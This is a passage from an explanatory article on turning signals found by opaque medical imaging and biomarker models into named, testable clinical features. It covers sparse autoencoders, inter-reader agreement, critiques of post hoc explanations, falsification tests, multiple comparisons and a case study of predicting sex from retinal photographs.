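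The ten extra scans helped catch names that fit only the first examples. However, a name could pass by fitting six of the ten, and the protocol did not require it to be rare in other clusters. A term such as "drusen" (deposits under the retina) might fit most scans in several clusters. In the theorem's terms, the check covered recall better than precision. The teams could have measured both by scoring a mixed set of scans for the named feature without knowing which cluster each came from.

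The study also did not test whether the ophthalmologists' descriptions of the clusters predict anything. Holland and colleagues predicted the time until late disease from each scan's similarity to the clusters, and measuring that similarity requires the network. The average error was 0.75 years, compared with 0.76 for the existing grading system. The improvement was larger for the atrophic form, from 0.69 to 0.63 years, but that prediction also used the clusters, not the descriptions. The researchers call the clusters proposals that clinicians still have to refine.

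### Sparse autoencoders and names written by language models

Another approach looks for nameable features in a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the unrelated things that a single unit of a network can respond to. It takes the list of numbers $e$ that a model computes for an input, and rewrites it as a list of features $z$, only a few of which can be active at once:

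$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_1(e - b_1) + b_2)\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_2 z + b_3$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to 0. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimize the squared difference between $e$ and $\hat{e}$. Because the autoencoder rebuilds each input from only $k$ features, each feature tends to take on a narrower meaning. For example, if one unit of a retinal network responds to both haemorrhages and blurred photographs, the autoencoder may represent them with separate features.

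Movva and colleagues' method, HypotheSAEs, combines this with a language model that names the features. They applied it to text rather than images, to find what predicts clicks on headlines, ratings in restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in Congress. A regression selected the features that predicted the target. For each one, GPT-4o compared ten texts in which the feature was strongly active with ten in which it was weakly active, and proposed a name. One feature, named "asks a question directly to the reader", was associated with fewer clicks.

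The researchers then tested each name by giving a smaller language model only the name and 200 new texts, half with strong feature activity and half with weak, and having it mark the texts that fitted the name. They made three names for each feature and kept the one with the best combination of precision and recall. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a language model predicts from the name alone where in a text the feature will be active.

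The same test would work with people. In the mug-shot study, new participants could have received the phrase "well-groomed" and judged the morphed pairs without feedback. If they had done no better than chance, the name would have failed the test, no matter how many of the first group had agreed on it.

On held-back texts, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant when tested together, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Most individual effects were small, and in the headline data no significant hypothesis alone reached an AUC above 0.58. Language models wrote the names and scored the held-back texts, so a misunderstanding common to both steps could have gone unnoticed. Because the autoencoder worked on general-purpose descriptions of text, the hypotheses are about the data, not about what an outcome-trained model uses.

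*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) presents an extension that selects features that predict the target after accounting for variables the researcher chooses. A medical team could use it to look only for features that add predictive information beyond age, sex and the known signs. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Beattie and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of autoencoders for discovery from images.

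Autoencoders have also had a series of negative results. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these results mostly concern attempts to act on known concepts, and that autoencoders are better suited to finding unknown ones. They developed HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in that conclusion. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that features can have several meanings or duplicate one another. A single name for a feature with several meanings will have low recall.

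### A named feature in blood DNA

In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente used a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades, a medical model that Prima Mente trained on DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a classifier built on Pleiades that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The classifier's labels were clinical diagnoses of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease, so it was not an outcome-trained model either.

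Nine autoencoder features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The team had expected methylation to carry most of the signal. Fragment length is an ideal named feature because anyone with the sequencing data can count the base pairs without Pleiades.

The team then built a simple model from length alone, without using Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that a selection procedure chose in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the training data. They built rival models in the same way and tested all the models on 25 people from another group of patients.

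| Measurements in the simple model | AUC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is the right kind of test because it shows whether the named feature works without the original model. But with only 25 people, the intervals overlap widely, so the data do not establish Goodfire's claim that fragment length generalises better than the other measurements. Resampling is also a limited safeguard against chance results, because every resample comes from the same 81 people.

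The final classifier had an AUC of 0.51 on a separate set of people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, although a classifier that fails on new datasets would give the same result. The team acknowledges that fragment length might reflect a confounder or how the samples were collected, and says that validation in larger groups is under way.

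### Writing a definition that others can use

Fragment length has its own unit, but most visual features need a written definition. Without a number, each reader would have to decide which drusen count as "large". Some clinical signs already have a definition. In the macular degeneration study, the graders counted drusen only if they were at least 63 micrometres across, and placed atrophy in one category starting at 250 micrometres and another starting at 1,000.

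The paler eyelid margin that Lang and colleagues linked to high HbA1c shows what a definition has to settle. A first version, with invented limits, might read:

> Score the middle third of the lower eyelid's margin. Pallor is present if the margin is lighter than the skin 5 millimetres below it along at least half of that length. If the margin is pale in patches, add the lengths of the patches together. Exclude eyes with makeup or a scar on the lid, and photographs in which a flash reflection touches the scored part.

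The inclusion rule specifies where to look, what to compare and how much is enough to count. The exclusion rules remove cases in which something else, such as makeup, could imitate the feature. Exclusions also limit a study's conclusions, so a study that leaves out everyone who wears eye makeup supports no conclusion about those people. Researchers should apply the rules before they know the outcomes and report how many cases each rule removed.

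Readers also need photographs that fall just on either side of the limit, each with the correct score and the reason for it. The photographs should be real because StylEx's images can exaggerate a feature, and a reader who has trained only on them may not recognise the ordinary version.

Two or more readers should then score the same images independently, without seeing the model's prediction or the outcome. Simple percentage agreement is misleading, because readers who rarely report a feature will agree on most images by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

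$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of images on which two readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had scored at random but reported the feature as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| 100 images | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers report it | 15 | 1 |
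| Only reader A reports it | 5 | 4 |
| Only reader B reports it | 5 | 4 |
| Neither reports it | 75 | 91 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.68 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The readers agree slightly more often on the rare feature, but almost entirely because both usually report that it is absent. When one reader reports it, the other agrees only one time in five. For features with ordered grades, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

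A low kappa usually means the definition needs improving. The readers can discuss the images they disagreed on, rewrite the rule and score a fresh set. They must finish this during the exploration stage, before anyone opens the held-back data. A high kappa means that the readers apply the same rule, but not that the rule captures what the model uses. For example, two readers could agree on every image because both mistake makeup for pallor.

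Averaging several readers is the other remedy. If the scores of two readers for the same image correlate at $r$, and their errors are independent, the average of $k$ readers has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r},$$

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between images. In the mug-shot study, two people's grooming scores for the same photograph correlated at only 0.14, whereas their estimates of age correlated at 0.74. With about 11 grooming ratings per photograph in the validation set, the reliability of the average was about 0.64. Perfect ratings might therefore have explained 3.9% of the variation in the network's predictions instead of 2.5%.

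Specialists' time is expensive compared with online ratings. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a study needs about 25 readers per image if $r$ is 0.14, but only four if a clearer definition raises $r$ to 0.5. For 500 pathology slides, that would reduce the number of readings from 12,500 to 2,000.

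## Telling a checkable claim from a post hoc story

However well researchers define a feature, some critics doubt that explanations of opaque models produce any knowledge at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation, which researchers produce after training a model that nobody can read directly, does not faithfully describe what the model computes.
2. Experts can find a reason for almost anything an explanation seems to show.
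3. An unfaithful explanation that experts would have accepted whatever it showed is not evidence.

If all three premises hold, we learn nothing about the model or the world from these explanations. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam raised this kind of objection to explainable AI in health care. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) had already argued more broadly against explaining opaque models.

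### The case against post hoc explanations

Rudin argues that every explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. If a simplified model agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

Two models can make very similar predictions in different ways. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether people will be arrested again after leaving prison. It uses their age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. A simple rule based on race could therefore reproduce the model's predictions fairly well, but it would be a false account of how the model makes them.

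With images, the explanation may also be too vague to be wrong. Rudin shows two nearly identical attention maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think it explained the correct answer.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to humans, and calls conflating the two dangerous. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* points out that people have to decide for themselves what an attribution map means, and tend to favour meanings that confirm their beliefs. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

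Some experiments support this worry. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about Ghassemi's views, describes one in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when they had no explanation. The review *To explain or not to explain* also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. But these experiments support the second premise only indirectly, because they tested whether people notice wrong predictions rather than wrong explanations.

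The first premise is too strong for finding new signs. An explanation meant to replace the whole model must be wrong somewhere, but a statement about one feature can be incomplete without being false. "Darkening the arteries lowers the predicted haemoglobin" leaves out most of what a model does, but researchers can check it by darkening the arteries. Rudin is mainly concerned with high-stakes decisions such as parole, and she accepts that opaque models can help discover knowledge, although they are not usually the final goal.

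### A hypothesis can come from anywhere

The third premise matters only if researchers use the explanation as evidence. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that they don't have to. Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A model's opacity is a problem if its output is itself the finding, but if the output only suggests where to look, the finding depends on the test that follows.

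In Duede's clearest example, mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a neural network that predicted the signature from geometric measurements with about 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Gradients, the same quantities that the simplest attribution maps display, pointed to three of the measurements. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, constructed knots that violated it, and revised it. They then proved the revised version, and the proof can be checked without the network or the gradients.

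Medicine has no equivalent of a proof, so claims have to be tested on new observations. Duede notes that high accuracy on a random test set usually falls short of the justification scientific disciplines require. A few hundred more patients from the same hospital are only a start, because their data can share that hospital's peculiarities.

This reply works for claims about patients and about the body, but not for claims about the model. If a team finds that eyelid paleness predicts high blood sugar, it doesn't matter whether the idea came from a faithful explanation. But a team that says its network relies on eyelid paleness has to show that the explanation is faithful. Unfaithful explanations also waste time and money, because researchers end up testing features that were never promising.

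Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that our understanding is usually limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than by the model's opacity. Her first example is a model whose rule everyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a grid and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of the same kind. The board became segregated, but the model explained nothing about real cities until researchers had evidence that people choose homes in this way.

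She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from skin photographs, and dermatologists have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

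The third network predicts from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay. Given five photographs of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose. It could have been just as accurate if the theory were false, so its accuracy doesn't test the theory.

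Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that evidence linking a model to the world is not enough to explain anything. A great deal of good evidence supports AlphaFold2's predictions of protein structure, but those predictions don't show why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig therefore want researchers to use explanation methods to form hypotheses about the world, and to accept a hypothesis only if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

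Engineers have made similar proposals. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, suggests comparing the "machine view" (the data a model relied on) with what scientists already know, and investigating where the two differ. The machine view has to be accurate, reproducible and understandable. Mengaldo also assumes that the model has learned something causal, but acknowledges that it may have learned spurious correlations instead. The assumption matters because a model that relies on eyeliner differs from medical knowledge just as much as one that has found a new sign of disease.

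In *Explainable AI* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo warn that explanations can be "illusory" and call for measures of their faithfulness and stability. Mengaldo calls an explanation "only a lead" in the NUS College of Design and Engineering's *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026), which also mentions a study in which several tools highlighted different parts of an ECG for the same prediction. Researchers who use the proposed framework still have to decide which results would make them give up a lead.

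### Six tests and what would fail them

For a named feature F, the tests are:

| Claim | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| 1. The model responds to F | Changing F alone moves the score no more than an equally large change to something else |
| 2. Readers can score F without the model | Agreement between independent readers is below a limit the team chose beforehand |
| 3. F predicts the outcome in held-back data | The outcome is no more common with F than without it, or the difference runs the other way |
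| 4. F adds to the known features | The difference disappears among patients who are alike on the known features |
| 5. F accounts for a stated share of the model's score or accuracy | The share is smaller than stated |
| 6. A proposed mechanism produces F and the outcome | A new measurement contradicts what the mechanism predicts |

If F fails the first test, the team has to drop only the claim that the model found it. If F fails the second, the team has to define it better before continuing.

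*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a useful condition for the first test, that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Asking experts whether altered images seem to show F hardly meets this condition, since they have often just named F from those images. A better check is to edit F in real images that weren't used to name it, make an equally large edit elsewhere as a control, and compare the changes in score. Repeating the check on a network with random parameters shows whether the response depends on what the model learned.

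Other good results can't replace this test. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied training methods intended to make models rely on the right evidence. Some made explanations more plausible or made models less vulnerable to misleading shortcuts, but neither improvement reliably made the explanations more faithful. So a model may work well in a new hospital and give sensible-looking explanations that don't describe how it makes its predictions.

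### A feature that predicts death but adds nothing

Suppose a team tests F in 1,000 cancer patients, 100 of whom die. Doctors already know each patient's stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread.

| Deaths | With F | Without F |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 30 of 200 (15%) | 70 of 800 (8.75%) |
| Advanced stage | 28 of 160 (17.5%) | 42 of 240 (17.5%) |
| Early stage | 2 of 40 (5%) | 28 of 560 (5%) |

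F passes the third test. Patients with F die 1.7 times as often as patients without it, and a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time if F were unrelated to death.

But F fails the fourth test, because it makes no difference among patients at the same stage. The overall difference arises because 80% of patients with F have advanced cancer, compared with 30% of those without it:

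$$0.8 \times 17.5\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 15\%, \qquad 0.3 \times 17.5\% + 0.7 \times 5\% = 8.75\%$$

Stage alone predicts death with an AUC of 0.67, and adding F leaves it at 0.67. Testing F in another hospital would not reveal the problem if F is more common in advanced cancer there too.

F could still be useful where nobody has recorded the stage. It could also be part of the process that makes the cancer spread. In that case, comparing patients at the same stage would hide its effect, because F would do its harm by advancing the stage. The team therefore has to decide before the test whether it is claiming that F helps predict death when the stage is already known or that F helps cause the spread. The fourth test addresses only the first claim.

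A feature can also pass the fourth test because a known feature was recorded inaccurately. Suppose the hospital mistakenly records a fifth of the advanced patients as early, whether or not they have F. The group recorded as early now contains 72 patients with F and 608 without it. At the true death rates, about 7.6 of the 72 would die (10.6%) and about 36.4 of the 608 (6.0%). F now seems to add a good deal of information beyond stage, but only because it partly corrects the hospital's mistakes. Researchers should therefore compare F with the most precise measurements of the known features they can get.

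### Counting every candidate

A team that tests 50 useless features at the 5% level will make 2.5 false findings on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 92%.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many features the team tried. The difference in the cancer example has a p-value of about 0.008, so a useless feature would do at least this well about 0.8% of the time. That is good evidence if F was the only candidate, but weak evidence if F was the best of 50, because about a third of searches through 50 useless features would find at least one that did as well.

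One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 candidates, each must pass at 0.1% instead of 5%, which brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%. F would not pass. With the same death rates, F would need about 1,560 patients to reach that level, so the correction can also reject real features in small studies. It is usually more efficient to choose one candidate from the exploration data and test only that one on the held-back data.

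Teams can easily undercount their candidates. A team that tries one feature with five cut-offs, two outcomes and five groups of patients has run 50 tests, even if its paper describes only one. Researchers should fix the feature's definition, the outcome and the group before they open the held-back data.

A team should also predict the direction of each effect before testing it. Chance findings are equally likely to run in either direction, so if the team commits to one direction for each of the 50 features and ignores significant results in the other, the expected number of false findings falls from 2.5 to 1.25. A team that accepts either direction and finds a reason afterwards should still expect 2.5.

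### How much of the model a feature explains

Without the fifth test, a minor feature could be mistaken for a full explanation of a model's predictions. Duede describes a network that predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities, one after another, and found three that explained nearly all the variation. By contrast, the two facial features from the mug-shot study together explained only 6% of the variation in that study's network's predictions.

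A feature can explain a large share of the variation in a model's scores even if the model doesn't use it. In the cancer example, suppose a model detects only the stage from the image, and gives advanced patients a risk of 17.5% and early patients a risk of 5%. F still explains a sixth of the variation in the scores, because it is more common in advanced cancer. F alone has an AUC of 0.56, which is a third of the way from guessing to the model's 0.67. A team could report both figures as a success, even though the model doesn't use F and F doesn't improve predictions once the stage is known.

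It is more informative to measure what F adds once the known features are in the comparison. Let $K$ stand for the known features and $M$ for the model's score. The share of the model's extra accuracy that F recovers is

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{K+F} - \text{AUC}_K}{\text{AUC}_{K+M} - \text{AUC}_K}.$$

The known features might reach an AUC of 0.70 alone, 0.80 with the model's score added, and 0.73 with F added instead. F then recovers 30% of the accuracy that the score adds. In the cancer example, the model adds no accuracy beyond stage, so there is none for F to recover.

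A proposed feature can explain very different shares of a model's score and of its accuracy. In the knee study, known readings explained most of the variation in the network's predictions but did not account for the predictions' relation to pain. Before the test, a team should therefore say which share it means and state a minimum for it.

### Predicting something not yet measured

Even a feature that passes the first five tests may stop working when circumstances change. Boge and Mosig illustrate this with scurvy. An eighteenth-century experiment had shown that lemons cured sailors, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Some ships carried juice that had become ineffective after being boiled or stored in copper tubes, and others carried West Indian limes instead of Mediterranean lemons. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures and led to a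 cheap synthetic remedy. If nobody knows why a feature predicts death, it could likewise fail for no apparent reason when hospitals change their scanners or treatments.

A proposed mechanism needs evidence that distinguishes it from its rivals. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains a new result $R$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid R) - P(H \mid \text{not } R)}{P(H \mid R) + P(H \mid \text{not } R)}$$

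The measure is 1 if $H$ explains the result perfectly, 0 if $H$ is irrelevant to it, and −1 if $H$ would explain the absence of the result. Suppose $H$ and one rival start out equally likely. If $H$ gives the result a probability of 90% and the rival gives it 10%, then $H$ has a probability of 0.9 if the result occurs and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the measure is 0.8. If both give the result a probability of 90%, $H$ stays at 0.5 either way and the measure is 0. The result fits $H$ very well but gives no reason to prefer $H$ to the rival.

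Many explanations in pathology fit what experts already knew without testing it. Attention maps from a network that detects microsatellite instability, the DNA-repair fault in some colorectal cancers, highlighted areas rich in mucus. This fits the accepted mechanism, but pathologists already knew that mucus accompanies the fault and used that knowledge to interpret the maps, so the maps could not also test the mechanism. Boge and Mosig say that such an explanation makes no "use-novel predictions", meaning predictions that played no part in constructing it.

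Schuhmacher and colleagues designed a check that their interpretation of a neural network could have failed. The network classified images of tissue as tumorous or not, and the areas it highlighted seemed to contain cancer cells, though it might have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels. The team compared the highlighted areas with those that a separate staining experiment marked as tumour, and found them consistent. Boge and Mosig point out that this improves our understanding of the model, not of cancer.

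Their example from drug research includes a hypothesis that failed. Some compounds act on two proteins instead of one, and chemists want to know which structures make this possible. If these compounds share some general structure, a model trained to recognise them for one pair of proteins should also work for another pair. Feldmann and Bajorath tested this, and the models typically did no better than guessing. In a later study, they and colleagues looked for structures specific to each pair.

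### Two explanations for results in the wrong direction

A post hoc story would often also fit the opposite of the result it explains. Evolutionary biologists call such accounts just-so stories. Gould and Lewontin complained that, with enough effort, someone can find a purpose for any trait of any animal. Boge and Mosig conclude that scientists should test each such explanation on further data rather than reject them all.

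Two attributes that Lang and colleagues found with StylEx show how easily experts can explain a surprising result. The first is the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. A thicker ring lowered the model's predicted chance of high HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. This surprised the expert panel, because HbA1c tends to rise with age. After looking more closely at the dataset, they suggested survivorship bias as the cause. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain may be unusually healthy.

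This explanation could well be true. But if a thicker ring had raised the predicted chance, the panel could have said that older people have higher HbA1c. Because they could have explained either result, finding an explanation is not evidence that it is right.

The referral explanation becomes checkable once it rules something out. If referrals are responsible, the ring should not be associated with lower HbA1c among patients at their first visit, before the programme has referred any of them. If instead older people with diabetes control their blood sugar better, perhaps because they take their medication more regularly, the association should appear at the first visit too. Researchers could compare the two explanations by measuring the ring in first-visit photographs. If the association is as strong there as in later visits, the referral explanation fails.

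The second attribute is collarbone height in chest X-rays, which affected the model that predicted whether a patient was Black. Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, which hospitals usually take while the patient is lying down. Black patients in the United States are hospitalised more often, so the panel expected higher collarbones to raise the predicted chance that a patient was Black, but they lowered it. The panel also considered a curved upper spine, which makes the collarbones appear lower and often accompanies low bone density. But low bone density is more strongly associated with white patients, so this explanation also implied that higher collarbones would raise the predicted chance.

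The panel then proposed that the effect came from the training data, where the ratio of white to Black patients was higher among bedside X-rays than among standard ones. This explanation is better supported than the one for the corneal ring because it starts from a known imbalance in the data. But nobody has shown that the imbalance produces the effect, and Lang and colleagues say a complete explanation needs further investigation.

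Researchers could test the panel's explanation by changing the imbalance in the training data. They would train new networks on data in which Black patients make up the same share of bedside and standard X-rays, then raise the collarbones in test images. If the panel is right, this should no longer change the predictions. If the researchers reverse the imbalance, higher collarbones should raise the predicted chance that a patient is Black. The explanation fails if higher collarbones still lower that chance in both cases.

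Teams can also measure how readily their own experts rationalise. They could show a panel a set of attributes, half with the true direction and half with the direction reversed, without revealing which are which. If the experts convincingly explain 90% of the true directions and 80% of the reversed ones, an explanation from this panel raises the chance that a direction is true only from 50% to 53%. If they explained only 10% of the reversed directions, an explanation would raise the chance to 90%.

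## A case from ophthalmology: sex from retinal photographs

Predicting a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina has no clinical use, because the answer is already in the patient's record. The task is still a good test of methods for naming the signal a model has found. The label is almost always correct, most medical image datasets include it, and the two groups are usually about the same size. Neural networks do the task well, and Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists knew of no sign that separates men's retinas from women's. In one test, 26 ophthalmologists saw pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and picked out the man's 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

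### Lower accuracy in diseased eyes

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came close to it without writing any code. They gave 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 and correctly identified sex in 86.5% of the Biobank photographs kept for validation.

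On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. The drop came almost entirely from the 108 eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. The network classified 69.4% of those correctly, compared with 85.4% of the rest. Korot and colleagues inferred that the fovea matters for the prediction.

This is like an ablation experiment in which disease takes the place of the mask, but it has no control group of eyes diseased only away from the fovea. It needs one because eyes with disease at the fovea often have disease elsewhere too. The abstract calls the other 144 eyes healthy, but the team had checked only that the fovea was free of disease. The network may also have done badly because most UK Biobank participants are healthy, so it had seen few lesions of any kind.

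Image quality could also matter. Specialists had rejected 714 Biobank photographs because they could not see the macula, optic disc and main vessels well enough. The network still identified sex correctly in 77.0% of these, so it can do fairly well without a clear view of every structure.

A later experiment makes unfamiliarity with disease a more plausible explanation. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on eyes with diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's small vessels caused by diabetes. The networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 with only 2,071 training photographs. They did at least as well as similar networks trained on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes, so this disease does not eliminate the signal. Researchers could test the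 fovea's role by masking it in healthy eyes and comparing the effect with that of a mask of the same size elsewhere on the retina.

### Fourteen hypotheses from altered photographs

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), the same group had already made the most complete attempt to name the signal. They divided the work into four phases and used new photographs for each round of testing.

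In the first phase, the researchers trained a network to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. Its AUC was 0.66 on test photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on others from Vancouver General Hospital. A second network, trained on shuffled labels, did no better than chance.

The second phase, which they call inspiration, produced the hypotheses. Attribution maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. The maps combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check, so some of the maps' fine detail may come from edges in the photograph.

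The team learned more by gradually changing photographs to raise the network's score for one sex. Versions altered towards "male" gained thick, tubular structures that looked like vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges and more contrast. In versions altered towards "female", the disc faded. The team drew two themes from these changes, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc, and turned them into 14 measurable predictions, each specifying the direction of the difference between the sexes.

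For the measurements, an ophthalmologist supervised the outlining of the disc and the marking of the fovea, and a separate network traced the vessels. Software then turned the traces into a graph, with nodes where vessels divide or end and branches between them. The team tested all 14 predictions on 100 new photographs in the exploration phase, then retested nine of them on another 400 in the verification phase. The table gives the differences between the sexes in standard deviations.

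| Prediction | Measurement | 100 photographs | 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branches in men | Number of branches | 1.07 | **0.27** |
| More nodes in men | Number of nodes | 0.98 | **0.30** |
| Longer vessels in men | Total length of all branches | 0.79 | **0.21** |
| Larger disc in men | Area, adjusted for the distance from disc to fovea | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| More vessels in men, upper outer quarter | Share of pixels that are vessel | 0.61 | **0.19** |
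| More vessels in men, whole photograph | Same | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Larger vessel-free zone in women | Largest circle around the fovea without vessels | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed |
| More vessels in men, lower outer quarter | Share of pixels that are vessel | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed |
| More vessels in men, macula | Same | 0.39 | Not retested |
| Darker area around the disc in men | Brightness of a ring around the disc | 0.35 | **0.24** |

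The five bold results were significant after a correction for testing nine predictions. The four predictions missing from the table concerned the disc's brightness, the sharpness of its edge and the vessels in the two quarters nearest the nose. None was significant in the first 100 photographs. The paper is inconsistent about macular vessels. They are listed in the text among the nine predictions that passed exploration, but the verification results cover vessels in the whole photograph instead.

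### What survived on new photographs

All the differences shrank on new photographs, and the one in disc area nearly vanished. A team that had stopped after 100 photographs would have reported a larger disc as one of its strongest findings. Some shrinkage is normal, because features that pass a small test often do so partly by chance. But the difference in nodes fell by 0.68, about three times the standard error, so the two sets of photographs may also have differed.

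The evidence for the five significant results is weaker than it appears. The reported P values match one-sided tests, which count only half of the chance results a two-sided test would count. One-sided tests are defensible when a team has predicted the direction of a difference, but only nodes, branches and the darker ring would have passed two-sided tests. The 500 photographs also came from only 367 patients. Photographs of the same person tend to be alike, so treating them as independent makes P values too small. Total vessel length and vessels in the upper outer quarter passed so narrowly that correcting for this might make them non-significant.

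Three of these five results largely measure the same thing, because a vessel that divides once more adds to the number of nodes and branches and usually to the total length.

The differences are also small. If a measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes and differs by $d$ standard deviations, its AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For the number of nodes, $d = 0.30$ gives an AUC of 0.58. In a random pair, the man's eye has more nodes 58% of the time.

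### Teaching people the features

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to tell the sexes apart. The 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs each judged 100 pairs, trained for about 15 minutes and judged 100 pairs again. The training began with a short presentation of the features. Participants then practised on 50 pairs and saw the right answer after each one.

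| Picked the man's eye | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% | 2.64 |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% | 2.28 |

The effect sizes are very large, but they measure the gain relative to the spread of participants' scores, which was small. An effect size of 2.64 here means a gain of about 14 percentage points, and the ophthalmologists still got a third of the pairs wrong.

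Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. The team compares this with a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill that was thought to take years of practice. Once researchers explained one simple distinguishing feature, beginners quickly did as well as professionals, so finding the feature may be harder than learning to see it.

The named features probably don't account for the whole gain, though. If several features are independent, their combined difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the five that survived, that is

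$$\sqrt{0.27^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.21^2 + 0.19^2 + 0.24^2} \approx 0.55,$$

which gives an AUC of 0.65. Because three of the features overlap, a more realistic calculation uses only nodes, the upper outer quarter and the darker ring, and gives 0.62. That would take exact measurements, yet people judging by eye got 66% of pairs right. Either the test pairs differed more than the 400 verification photographs did, or participants picked up something else from the practice pairs. A group that practised with feedback but never heard about the features would help to separate these explanations. Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants had learned from feedback alone.

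The trained participants did about as well as the network, and Delavari and colleagues see this as consistent with people having acquired all of its knowledge. But people and the network could reach similar scores using different evidence, and the team never edited the features in a photograph to see whether the network's prediction changed. The study therefore supports a claim about men's and women's eyes but not about what the network uses.

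### More visible choroidal vessels

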